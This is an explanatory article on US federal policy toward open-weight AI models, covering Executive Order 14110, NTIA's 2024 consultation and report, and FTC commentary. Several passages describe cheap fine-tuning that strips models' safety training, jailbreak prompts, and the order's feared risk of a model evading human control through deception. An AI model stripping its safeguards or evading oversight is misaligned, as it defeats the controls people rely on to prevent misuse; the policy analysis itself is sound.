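# US federal policy on open-weight AI models: Executive Order 14110, the 2024 NTIA report and what followed

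## The October 2023 order and the public consultation

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma are examples of open-weight models. The developer of a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through a website or a programming interface (API). President Joe Biden made the publication of weights a formal question of federal policy on October 30, 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study whether the government should limit it. A Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected public comments in early 2024. That July, it advised the White House to monitor open-weight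 models but not to restrict them yet. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the debate over open weights continued.

### What changes when a developer publishes weights

A model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output through a long series of calculations with numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by showing it a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Training takes a great deal of data and computing power. Running the finished model takes far less, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it without asking the developer.

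They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. The final report of the consultation, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), gives the benign example of adding text from a language or culture that the original training data left out. But fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and because the results of that training are stored in the weights, further training can undo them. NTIA cites an experiment in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without reducing the model's performance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists similar results: Lermen and colleagues did the same to the 70-billion-parameter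 version, also for under $200, and Yang and colleagues broke down safety training with about a hundred examples.

Fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove refusals. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final".

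Users also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers with clever prompts, and researchers have removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI can respond by closing an account or patching the service, but a developer who has published weights can't see what people do with them or take them back. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call release irreversible in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

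The loss of oversight benefits some users. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and never send patient or customer data to the developer. But nobody then monitors the model for misuse. NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, where legal tools such as takedown requests are easier to apply than on a laptop.

### What the order required

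Among open-weight models, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) dealt only with "dual-use foundation models". Under section 3(k), such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights) and is useful across a wide range of contexts. It is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means it learns to predict parts of the data from other parts, without needing human labels. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

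The order lists three examples of such dangers. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Or it might evade human control through deception or obfuscation, a risk that NTIA's report later described as "as-yet speculative".

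A model meets the definition even if it ships with safeguards meant to keep users away from its unsafe capabilities. This matters a good deal for open weights, because if $200 is enough to remove the safeguards, it makes sense to judge the model without them. The wording about easy modification also covers a model that is harmless on release but that cheap fine-tuning would make dangerous. The size floor was the weaker part of the definition, since a small model can be dangerous too.

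Several parts of the order use this definition. Two of them, sections 4.2 and 4.6, matter most for open weights, and they differ greatly in force. Section 4.2 imposed duties. It invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and told the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days. Companies that were developing such models, or meant to, had to inform the government about:

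- their training runs, and how they protected them against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. These requirements applied to both open and closed models and did not stop companies from publishing weights.

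Section 4.6, on open weights, describes both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks" from published weights, including the removal of safeguards. It required a consultation and a report from the Secretary of Commerce, but no reports from companies. The Secretary, acting through the assistant secretary who heads NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, had to ask companies, academics, civil society and others for their views. The consultation had to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research (including safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing both. After consulting other agencies, the Secretary then had to send the President a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. The deadline was July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order.

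Section 4.6 restricted nothing. When the consultation opened, senior officials acknowledged that NTIA has no specific regulatory authority in this area, according to FedScoop's *Commerce opens comments on regulating certain influential AI models*. They would not say which agencies might have a role, and they admitted that open-weight models from abroad would be hard to address.

### The request for comment

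NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on February 21, 2024, with a deadline of March 27. It appeared in the Federal Register on February 26, leaving 30 days to respond. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that this was too short; the Chamber and other associations had already asked for an extension. By one count the request contained 52 questions, and most respondents addressed only one or two.

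One question in the consultation was how long after a closed model appears an open-weight model of similar performance follows. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) put the lag at about a year and a half. Stability AI, a company that releases open models, thought the lag was shrinking. It estimated that an open model had needed about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Withers (2024) saw reasons the lag might grow instead, because rising costs and growing secrecy could hold open developers back. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible. The answers varied widely, partly because commenters compared different things. NTIA nonetheless based much of its later advice on this lag.

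NTIA also asked what "widely available" means and whether to define it by a number of recipients, such as 10,000 or 1 million entities. In replies that NTIA quotes, GitHub, the code-hosting company, said that most things posted online stay obscure, so availability depends on whether platforms spread them. Hugging Face said that people can share weights privately or by torrent. Given these answers, a threshold based on the number of recipients looks unworkable, because that number can rise suddenly and nobody can count them.

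NTIA also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, and how reliably and at what cost. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, answered in effect that nobody could. NTIA asked whether hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub should refuse models that fail certain safety standards, and who would write those standards. It also asked whether the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would remain a useful measure of risk in the long term.

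### Who answered

NTIA received 332 written comments. Aaronson, who studies AI governance at George Washington University, counted 326 after removing duplicates in *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025). Individuals sent 241, firms 30, and think tanks and university groups 25. The rest came from nonprofits, trade associations and a few others. Aaronson found that most of those who gave their names had a direct stake, and that very few consumers took part.

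Nobody has published a careful count of the comments by position. The closest is an estimate in Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a newsletter post by Dean Ball, who was himself one of the commenters. Ball fed all 332 comments to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini and a second model, Claude 3 Opus, estimated that roughly 80% of the comments broadly favored open models. Ball did not check the figure by hand and guessed that the true share was closer to 70%. He also reported that nearly all the organizations that wanted bans or severe restrictions were AI safety nonprofits.

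The direction of the result is believable, even if the exact percentage is uncertain. But it doesn't measure public opinion, because the people who write to NTIA about model weights are not representative of the country. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 47% opposed it. The poll's wording mentioned biological weapons, which may have lowered support.

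The endnotes of NTIA's report quote more than thirty commenters, usually with page numbers. Aaronson's main complaint, that NTIA ignored what it had gathered and left all details of the public response out of the report, therefore goes too far. But the endnotes don't tally the comments, and they draw almost entirely on organizations, so the individuals who wrote three quarters of the comments hardly appear.

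### Against restrictions

Meta (2024) made the fullest case against restricting the publication of model weights. It argued that other countries would gladly fill the gap left by American restrictions, with no guarantee that their models would reflect American values. It cited the old US export controls on encryption in web browsers, many of which the government later rolled back as counterproductive. It also called the safety of closed models partly an illusion, because weights can leak or be stolen, and then only the developer knows enough to limit the damage.

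But Meta accepted that some highly advanced models might go to researchers first. It had released only a demo and a paper for Audiobox, a voice generator, because of the danger of impersonation, and it had kept back a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It wanted common standards for testing, and it wanted developers to decide whether to release their models. This position is narrower than "open source is safer" and easier to defend, but it depends on developers judging well when their mistakes could harm other people.

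The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, drew the same lesson from encryption and also argued that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risk. GitHub (2024) was more cautious. It treated the consultation as a way to gather evidence before deciding whether any policy was necessary, and it judged that the evidence so far did not justify government restrictions. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* records that Databricks, which sells data and AI software, wanted open weights allowed even for the most advanced models.

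Open models had some support inside the government. In a response that NTIA quotes, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it expected responsibly developed open models to be, on the whole, less prone to harm and misuse than models that outsiders cannot audit.

### Degrees of openness

Many commenters objected to the terms of the question. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, wrote that there is "no easy binary" between open and closed models. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) contains the most concrete alternative, a ladder of access:

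| Level of access | What outsiders get | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Gopher (Google DeepMind) |
| API | Answers from a model on the developer's servers, sometimes with fine-tuning | Gemini Ultra 1.0 (Google) |
| Restricted weights | Weights, for vetted researchers or developers | OPT, at its first release (Meta) |
| Full weights | Weights for anyone, under license terms; some or all of the code stays private | Llama 2 (Meta), Gemma (Google) |
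| Fully open | Weights, code and sometimes training data, without restrictions | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The ladder is useful for describing releases, and it shows that a hesitant developer has choices other than publishing everything or nothing. It settles little about policy, since Meta and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, both told NTIA that openness is a spectrum. The ladder also has one large step, between restricted and full weights. Google itself noted that once full weights are released, third parties can remove the safeguards and the release usually cannot be undone. For the risk that section 4.6 singles out, the choice is therefore still close to binary.

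### Tests and limits for the most capable models

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and, having seen no significant misuse, eventually published the full weights. But it offered GPT-3 only through an API and kept its later flagship models closed. In its comment, OpenAI (2024) gave a practical reason for withholding weights. Together with Microsoft, it had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations, and disrupted their work. It argued that if the weights had been published, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with the company.

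OpenAI proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create should test them for catastrophic risks and reduce any high risk before release, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. It would exempt smaller models because they seemed unlikely to be catastrophic and the tests might use up much of a small developer's budget. For an open release, OpenAI said, testers should also try what a malicious user would try, including fine-tuning. If a model still proved too dangerous, measures outside the model might give society time to prepare, such as early access for operators of critical infrastructure or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

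Google thought the benefits of many existing open models significantly outweighed the risks, but foresaw a class of models that might call for "a presumption against the open release of their weights". It suggested, as one possible guideline, that developers first offer their most capable models through an API for an extended period and publish the weights only if no major safety incident occurred. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety legislation, wanted the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

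Ball credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with supporting no restrictions on open models. That is fair to OpenAI and Google for the models of 2024. For later models, it leaves out their presumption against release, which would be a restriction if a government adopted it. The companies' views also fit their businesses fairly well. OpenAI sold access to closed models, Meta gave Llama away, and Google did some of both. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, warned NTIA about AI companies that stress the dangers of open models to shield themselves from competition.

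None of these proposals provided a usable cutoff. OpenAI's threshold was a budget, which is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and the cost of reaching a given ability falls over time. Google wanted to assess capabilities independently of size, but it listed when a model is "too risky" to release openly as an unanswered question. OpenAI wrote that the evidence could neither rule out catastrophic risks nor show that they were imminent, and it called the science of testing for them nascent. NTIA had four months left to turn the comments into advice for the President.

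## How the July 2024 report weighed risks and benefits, and the FTC's case on competition

NTIA released its report on July 30, 2024. In the press release, NTIA (2024) announced recommendations "embracing openness" in AI. In the report itself, NTIA was more guarded, writing that models were changing too fast to conclude whether open weights added more risks than benefits, either overall or in any single area. It based this position partly on the evidence and partly on what it chose to count as a risk of open weights.

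### The marginal-risk test

NTIA considered only marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add beyond those of closed models and other existing technology. A scammer can write phishing emails with an open model, with a closed one, or by hand, so a rule against publishing weights would do little about such harms. NTIA also wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

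NTIA took the idea from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models compares them with closed models and with older technology. Bommasani and others also put it to NTIA in a comment, naming search engines as an example of older technology. The endnotes quote more than a dozen other commenters who used or endorsed the approach, including Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla. In NTIA's version, a risk or benefit has to meet three conditions:

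- It differs in size between open and closed dual-use foundation models. A harm that both cause equally does not count.
- It is greater than for other technology, which includes search engines and AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

The limit to future releases is NTIA's addition to the definition it quotes from Kapoor and colleagues. NTIA reasoned that because nobody can recall published weights, a restriction works best on models that have not yet been released. It added that this matters mainly for policies that restrict weights, since other measures can still address models already in circulation.

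The drawback of this limit is that the total risk can grow large over many releases, even if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. NTIA partly recognized this, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another one. But the warning is separate from the test's three conditions, and none of them enforces it.

NTIA also admitted to a problem with the evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so their results provide a baseline but can't show what a future release would add. NTIA wrote that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". That would be too late for an open model, but if a dangerous ability appears in a closed model first, the government has some warning. NTIA's recommendations rely heavily on that possibility.

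### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

In July 2024, NTIA judged that no model, open or closed, offered "uplift", or extra help, with CBRN weapons beyond what people could find on the internet. The evidence was less firm than this statement suggests. The statement's only endnote gives a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. On the same page, NTIA said it was unclear how the weapons information from open models compares with that from closed models and search engines, and cautioned that earlier tests may not have covered all the available open models.

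The report distinguishes language models, which mostly repeat or explain existing information, from biological design tools, which are trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences and can produce new information, such as the design of an organism that does not occur in nature. NTIA thought that future models might become dangerous if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data, or if they got much better at reasoning in several steps. Someone with a design for a weapon would still have to obtain the materials and make it, which takes laboratory equipment and skill, and NTIA suggested that information may not be the biggest barrier.

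NTIA also called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. Hackers who attack often enough to collect their own data could fine-tune an open model on it. The security company CrowdStrike had already reported criminals using Llama 2. NTIA wrote in the body of the report that the model "may have helped" attackers download employees' login details, but in an endnote that it "has already helped" them. But free attack tools were already online, and Kapoor and colleagues had argued that hackers might not find it worthwhile to rebuild their methods around open models. The early evidence that models could break into websites on their own came from closed models. NTIA expected phishing and similar tricks to account for most of any added risk in the near term.

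Defenders also gain from open weights. A company can fine-tune an open model on sensitive security data without sending the data to anyone, and a model that finds software flaws can help the people who fix them. Outside researchers can study an open model's inner workings, and auditors can independently check a developer's safety claims. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing, but not sufficient for a thorough test. It did not conclude whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

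The report gives the order's third danger, that a model might evade human control, little more than a long endnote. NTIA reasoned that such harm would require abilities beyond those of any known system, and that the AI agents of the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. It did connect the risk to open weights, because users can remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended. But it concluded that it could not yet discuss the risk in any depth, a judgment that depended on how weak agents were in mid-2024.

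### Rivals and allies

According to NTIA, many American open models were then more advanced than most closed models from other countries. NTIA worried that "countries of concern" (the examples in the endnotes are Chinese) could use them. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to such countries to slow their training of powerful models, but a country that downloads a finished American model avoids much of that training. Its armed forces can run the model on their own machines, even with poor network connections, without the developer knowing.

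The Center for a New American Security also told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to train their own models, which performed similarly. So publishing a model can spread the methods behind it as well as the model itself. NTIA nevertheless considered it unknown how much open weights added to foreign military research. It noted that the state-backed hackers OpenAI had caught were using closed models, although open ones were available. This is fairly weak reassurance because, as OpenAI itself had said, it could not have caught them if they had been using open weights.

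The benefits NTIA saw also come from free access to the weights. If good American models cost nothing, other countries have less reason to build their own or adopt a rival's, and the United States gains influence over technical standards and norms. The report lists South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively support open models. NTIA added that applications built on American weights would not necessarily uphold democratic values. Both predictions are plausible, and because a government that allows publication can't choose who downloads the weights, it can't have one outcome without the other.

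### Sexual imagery and the size threshold

NTIA's most definite finding was that open models increased the risk of child sexual abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate imagery over both closed models and older technology. The provider of a closed model can block requests for such images, but a person with an open image generator needs only a set of pictures to fine-tune it to make them. Before generative AI, making a realistic fake took considerable time and skill with photo software. NTIA also feared that the volume of material would overwhelm the police and online platforms' safety teams. Closed models also contribute to the problem. One produced the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

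The findings on other social harms were weaker. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls that imitated Biden's voice using a proprietary voice-cloning model. Because such tools were on sale, NTIA doubted that open models had yet made the problem of political fakes substantially worse. It also cited researchers who think disinformation is harder to spread than to produce. NTIA saw that open models could both increase and reduce discrimination, because users can remove a model's protections against bias by fine-tuning it, but outsiders can also test an open model for bias more thoroughly.

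The finding on sexual imagery creates a difficulty for the size floor in the order's definition, which NTIA treated as 10 billion parameters. The models that people used to make abusive images were far smaller, as were other models that NTIA thought important:

| Model | Parameters | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 860 million | Image generator that people used to make abusive imagery |
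| Evo | 7 billion | Biological design tool that seemed to meet most of the definition's other requirements |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | Beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | Large enough for the definition |

No open text-to-image model had more than 10 billion parameters at the time. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from small models to the larger ones it had to report on. That extrapolation is hard to reconcile with NTIA's own test, which excludes harms that models below 10 billion parameters are equally capable of causing. On a strict reading of the test, the clearest harm from open weights was not a marginal risk of dual-use foundation models.

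Meta released Llama 3 8B after Biden signed the order. Better training made it at least as good as Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times its size, yet a rule based on size alone would have covered only the older model. NTIA expected that the number of parameters needed for advanced abilities might keep falling. A fixed minimum size would then miss a growing number of capable models, while a much lower minimum would cover a great many harmless ones.

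### The FTC staff's argument

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the independent agency that enforces US competition and consumer protection law, entered the debate before NTIA's report came out. On July 10, 2024, it published a blog post, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", under the byline of staff in its Office of Technology, not its chair, Lina Khan.

In a passage that NTIA quotes, the staff wrote that the history of open-source software, whose programmers make their code freely available, suggests open weights could bring more innovation and competition, better choice for consumers, and lower costs. Jung's *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting* quotes a further benefit, which is that some open-weight models run on a consumer's own device instead of a company's servers. This can improve privacy and security and make the models easier to audit.

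FTC staff preferred "open-weights" to "open source" because people had applied the latter to AI models with varying characteristics, according to WIRED's October 2025 article *The FTC Is Disappearing Blog Posts About AI*. The term they suggested means only that the developer has released the weights to the public. The distinction is useful because "open source" blurs the line that Google had drawn for NTIA between full weights and fully open models.

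The post covered risks as well as benefits. In Jung's summary, the danger comes from the "lowered costs and barriers" of open models, which also make the models attractive to small companies.

### Khan's speech

In a speech on July 25, 2024, at Y Combinator, a startup incubator in San Francisco, FTC Chair Lina Khan argued that open weights could help startups compete with the biggest technology companies (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2024).

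Khan argued that building a foundation model takes skilled engineers, expensive computing power and a great deal of data. The biggest companies already have these, and whoever controls them can shut smaller firms out. With an open-weight model, a startup can skip the training and spend its money on a product. It also depends less on the owner of a closed model, who can suddenly raise the price of API access. Khan said that open weights could free startups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers".

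Khan conceded several problems, including that a company may publish its models to attract developers, grow until they depend on it, and then stop publishing new ones. She compared this with Facebook, which, according to an FTC lawsuit, let outside developers build apps that worked with it and later restricted those that challenged it. The comparison is imperfect, because Facebook controlled the access it took away, while a company that has published weights can only withhold its next model. A startup could keep using the old model, but would still be hurt once that model fell behind.

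Khan also warned that a license might stop developers from using a model to compete meaningfully. She said criminals were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. This last concern overlaps with the area where NTIA found the clearest added risk.

### NTIA's doubts about competition

NTIA cited the FTC staff's post but expected open weights to do less for competition. It reasoned that advanced models cost a vast amount to train but very little to copy, and that markets for such goods tend to end up with a few large companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost around $100 million to train. Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which NTIA estimated would cost about $7 billion, while leading universities had hundreds. Published weights do not close that gap, and NTIA thought they were unlikely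 to have much effect on competition among the makers of the most advanced models.

The report was more optimistic about companies that build on those models, such as makers of chatbots, search engines or software for legal analysis. It largely agreed with Khan that open weights lower a startup's initial costs and protect it from an established company that might cut off its API access.

But NTIA also warned that open weights may create "the perception of more competition" while a few companies still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. Publishing weights can also strengthen the publisher if outsiders improve its model for free and the model becomes the standard. If nearly everyone built on one popular open model, they would share its flaws.

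Cloud computing is the weak point in Khan's argument. Many startups that download a large model must still rent machines to run it, and NTIA noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that market. Microsoft supported Llama 2 even though the model might take business from its partner OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted by NTIA said that offering developers a choice of models would help the company remain the leading cloud platform for AI. Open weights may make it easier for a startup to change cloud providers, but it still needs one. Khan called openness "just one way" to help startups, however, and the FTC was already investigating partnerships between AI companies and cloud providers.

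### TechFreedom's response and the removal of the post

TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, answered the staff's post at the FTC's open meeting on August 1. *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024) argued that the FTC should deal with the risks through its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. TechFreedom preferred this approach to SB 1047, which it said would create a state agency to license open-weight models and would punish well-meaning developers whose models other people misused. The bill in fact covered the most expensive models, whether open or closed.

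Existing law could work well against a company that sells an app for making fake nude images, but it is less useful against an anonymous person who has downloaded a model.

The staff's post is no longer on the FTC's website. WIRED found that from September 1, 2025, its address led to the Office of Technology's main page, and two people familiar with the matter said the Trump administration had removed it. According to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, at least three AI posts by Khan's staff disappeared, and Common Dreams wrote that the administration gave no explanation. Opposition to open weights is unlikely to be the reason, because on September 18 the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, made much the same case as the FTC staff. In a speech covered in Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025), she said that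 being able to build on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups".

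## The recommendation to monitor, and how it was meant to work

NTIA could not say whether open weights did more harm than good, but the order still required it to recommend a policy. It considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, and in an appendix it sketched how an agency might decide when to act.

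### The three options

NTIA listed several possible restrictions, including bans on publishing certain classes of weights, export controls, licenses for firms that receive weights, and even limits on access through an API or website. The government could also require staged releases, which OpenAI had tried voluntarily with GPT-2. The argument for all of these is that they keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. Limits on models trained on biological data might make it harder to produce a biological weapon, and limits on the most advanced models might stop rival countries from building on American work.

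NTIA objected mainly that restrictions would make advanced models harder for outsiders to examine and would slow research, including safety research. Investment and skilled people might move to countries with looser rules, and developers there could publish equally capable models anyway. A restriction could also fail to cover harmful models, as the order's minimum size would have excluded the small models that people used to make abusive images. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. NTIA thought that narrow restrictions might have smaller drawbacks than broad ones.

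Accepting openness would mean leaving companies and researchers to find and reduce the risks themselves. Promoting it would mean subsidies, favorable government purchasing rules or regulatory support. NTIA thought this option would burden developers least and might help universities regain some of the ground they had lost to companies in AI research. But it objected that the government would be less able to understand or prepare for the risks. It also objected that if a model created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it. The first objection applies mainly to the hands-off version, since a government that subsidizes open models can still test them.

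Monitoring would give the government time to hire staff and learn, and would let it aim any later measures at specific risks while the public kept the benefits of open models. But many parts of government would need new expertise, reporting duties would burden small companies, and forced disclosures might expose trade secrets. NTIA admitted that a badly run program could use up public money "without substantially mitigating risks".

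NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine definitively either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It therefore advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time" but to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. It also adopted parts of the third option, suggesting subsidies and pointing to the National AI Research Resource, a proposed program to give researchers computing power.

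Uncertainty could equally support holding models back until someone has shown them to be safe, so it does not justify this choice by itself. NTIA allowed publication in the meantime because it thought a ban would cut off much of the evidence the government needed. That loss matters, but the government can lift an unnecessary restriction, even if it may not recover the lost research, whereas nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Monitoring therefore makes sense only if it gives a warning before people download such a model.

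### Collecting evidence

For that warning, NTIA looked mainly to closed models. When the best closed models are ahead of open ones, their abilities are a leading indicator of what open models will be able to do later. NTIA therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of closed models by government staff or independent experts and, "where appropriate and where authority exists", to require them. Some of the heaviest duties in a policy on open weights would thus fall on companies that do not publish their models' weights.

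NTIA expected the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the government's standards agency, to test leading models before and after release. It also wanted independent researchers to have access to some closed models. It asked the government to set criteria for which open models should undergo testing before their developers published the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible. NTIA noted that the reports companies had to file under section 4.2 of the order already supplied some of the evidence.

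NTIA left the audits out of the fact sheet it published with the report (NTIA, 2024). The fact sheet's summary of evidence collection mentions only research and risk indicators, so anyone who read only the fact sheet would not have known that NTIA had recommended compulsory audits.

The government was also to keep a portfolio of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk it would choose indicators, set a threshold for each indicator, and list possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as how well an AI agent can act on the world outside the computer. Others would be social, such as how widely people use a system or how easily they can buy a material that would be dangerous in combination with AI. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would have to consider acting, but would not automatically impose a restriction.

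### The policymaking runway

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. Suppose testers find that a closed model can guide an untrained person through a serious cyberattack. If open models are a year behind, the government has about a year to decide whether to restrict open models with this capability or prepare in other ways, such as by strengthening the systems attackers would target. A restriction can do much less once the weights of such a model are public.

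To measure the runway, NTIA suggested comparing how open and closed models perform on complex tasks over time. The comparison would also show when an open model was about to catch up with or overtake a closed one.

The government would also need to decide which models to watch. NTIA thought the amount of computing used in training could serve as a first filter, but it listed ten factors to consider, including training data quality, number of users, and results on particular tasks. In a note to *Recommendations*, the web version of this part of the report, NTIA explained why it was unclear even whether to raise or lower a threshold. It cited a rule of thumb from the former head of the AI company Mosaic that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters every year. If a great many people could afford to train such models, rules for them might become unenforceable,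 which is a reason to raise the threshold. But if smaller models keep becoming more capable, the threshold would have to be lowered to avoid missing more of the dangerous ones.

### Acting on it

NTIA set a high bar for acting. It recommended that the government consider intervening once indicators crossed their thresholds so that the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. Elsewhere, it required only that the risks "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits. NTIA did not explain the difference or how to weigh, for example, a small chance of a biological attack against cheaper software for startups.

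The strictest response NTIA considered was to keep a model from the public altogether, including through an API. A milder one was to forbid publishing the weights but still let people use the model on the developer's servers. The government could also require platforms such as Hugging Face to keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA wrote that such limits would heavily burden developers of open models and "should require significant evidence of risk".

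In many cases NTIA expected measures downstream of the model to work better. If a model helps people make a dangerous object, the government can control the materials. Better email filters can stop phishing messages whichever model wrote them, and online platforms can remove abusive images. Another possibility was to limit access to datasets about CBRN weapons. These measures still work after a model's release.

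### The decision table

The appendix applies the three steps to one risk, that AI models might let more people make a weapon, and in smaller teams. NTIA separated this from the risk that skilled scientists might use AI to invent more powerful weapons, which would need its own assessment.

Evaluators would start by testing the best open and closed models. Experts on the weapon would then judge how much training a person needs to make it with a model's help, and where that person could get the materials. They would also check whether the model suggests substitutes that are easier to buy. The answers lead to a cell in a table, which contains one or more possible responses:

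- **Models:** restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model.
- **Materials:** restrict access to specific materials.
- **Fine-tuning:** put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through an API with certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Source of the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
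|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
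| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

In NTIA's example, someone with a specialized master's degree can make the weapon with a model's help and materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials.

Suppose the government restricts the materials by requiring both sellers and buyers to have licenses. The case then moves to the bottom row, where the entry for a master's degree is to do nothing, because the government has dealt with the danger without restricting any model weights. Now suppose a better model comes out, and a hobbyist with a bachelor's degree can follow its instructions. The case moves one column to the left, where the only entry is to restrict models, presumably because the materials are already tightly controlled and only the model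 is left to restrict.

NTIA offered the table only "to show how the decision-making process might work" and expressly did not propose its thresholds or responses. Specialists would have to write the real ones, and an agency could choose to recommend no response for a given cell. NTIA also wanted agencies that already tracked such risks by their own methods to keep the lead in their fields.

Even as an illustration, the table is odd in dropping controls on fine-tuning from its bottom row, which leaves no response milder than restricting models when the materials are hardest to get. NTIA gave no reason for this. The table also leaves out a model's benefits and the difference between open and closed models, on which the marginal-risk test depends. The first response partly accounts for that difference by covering closed models too, since restricting weights alone would achieve little if a closed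 model gave the same help.

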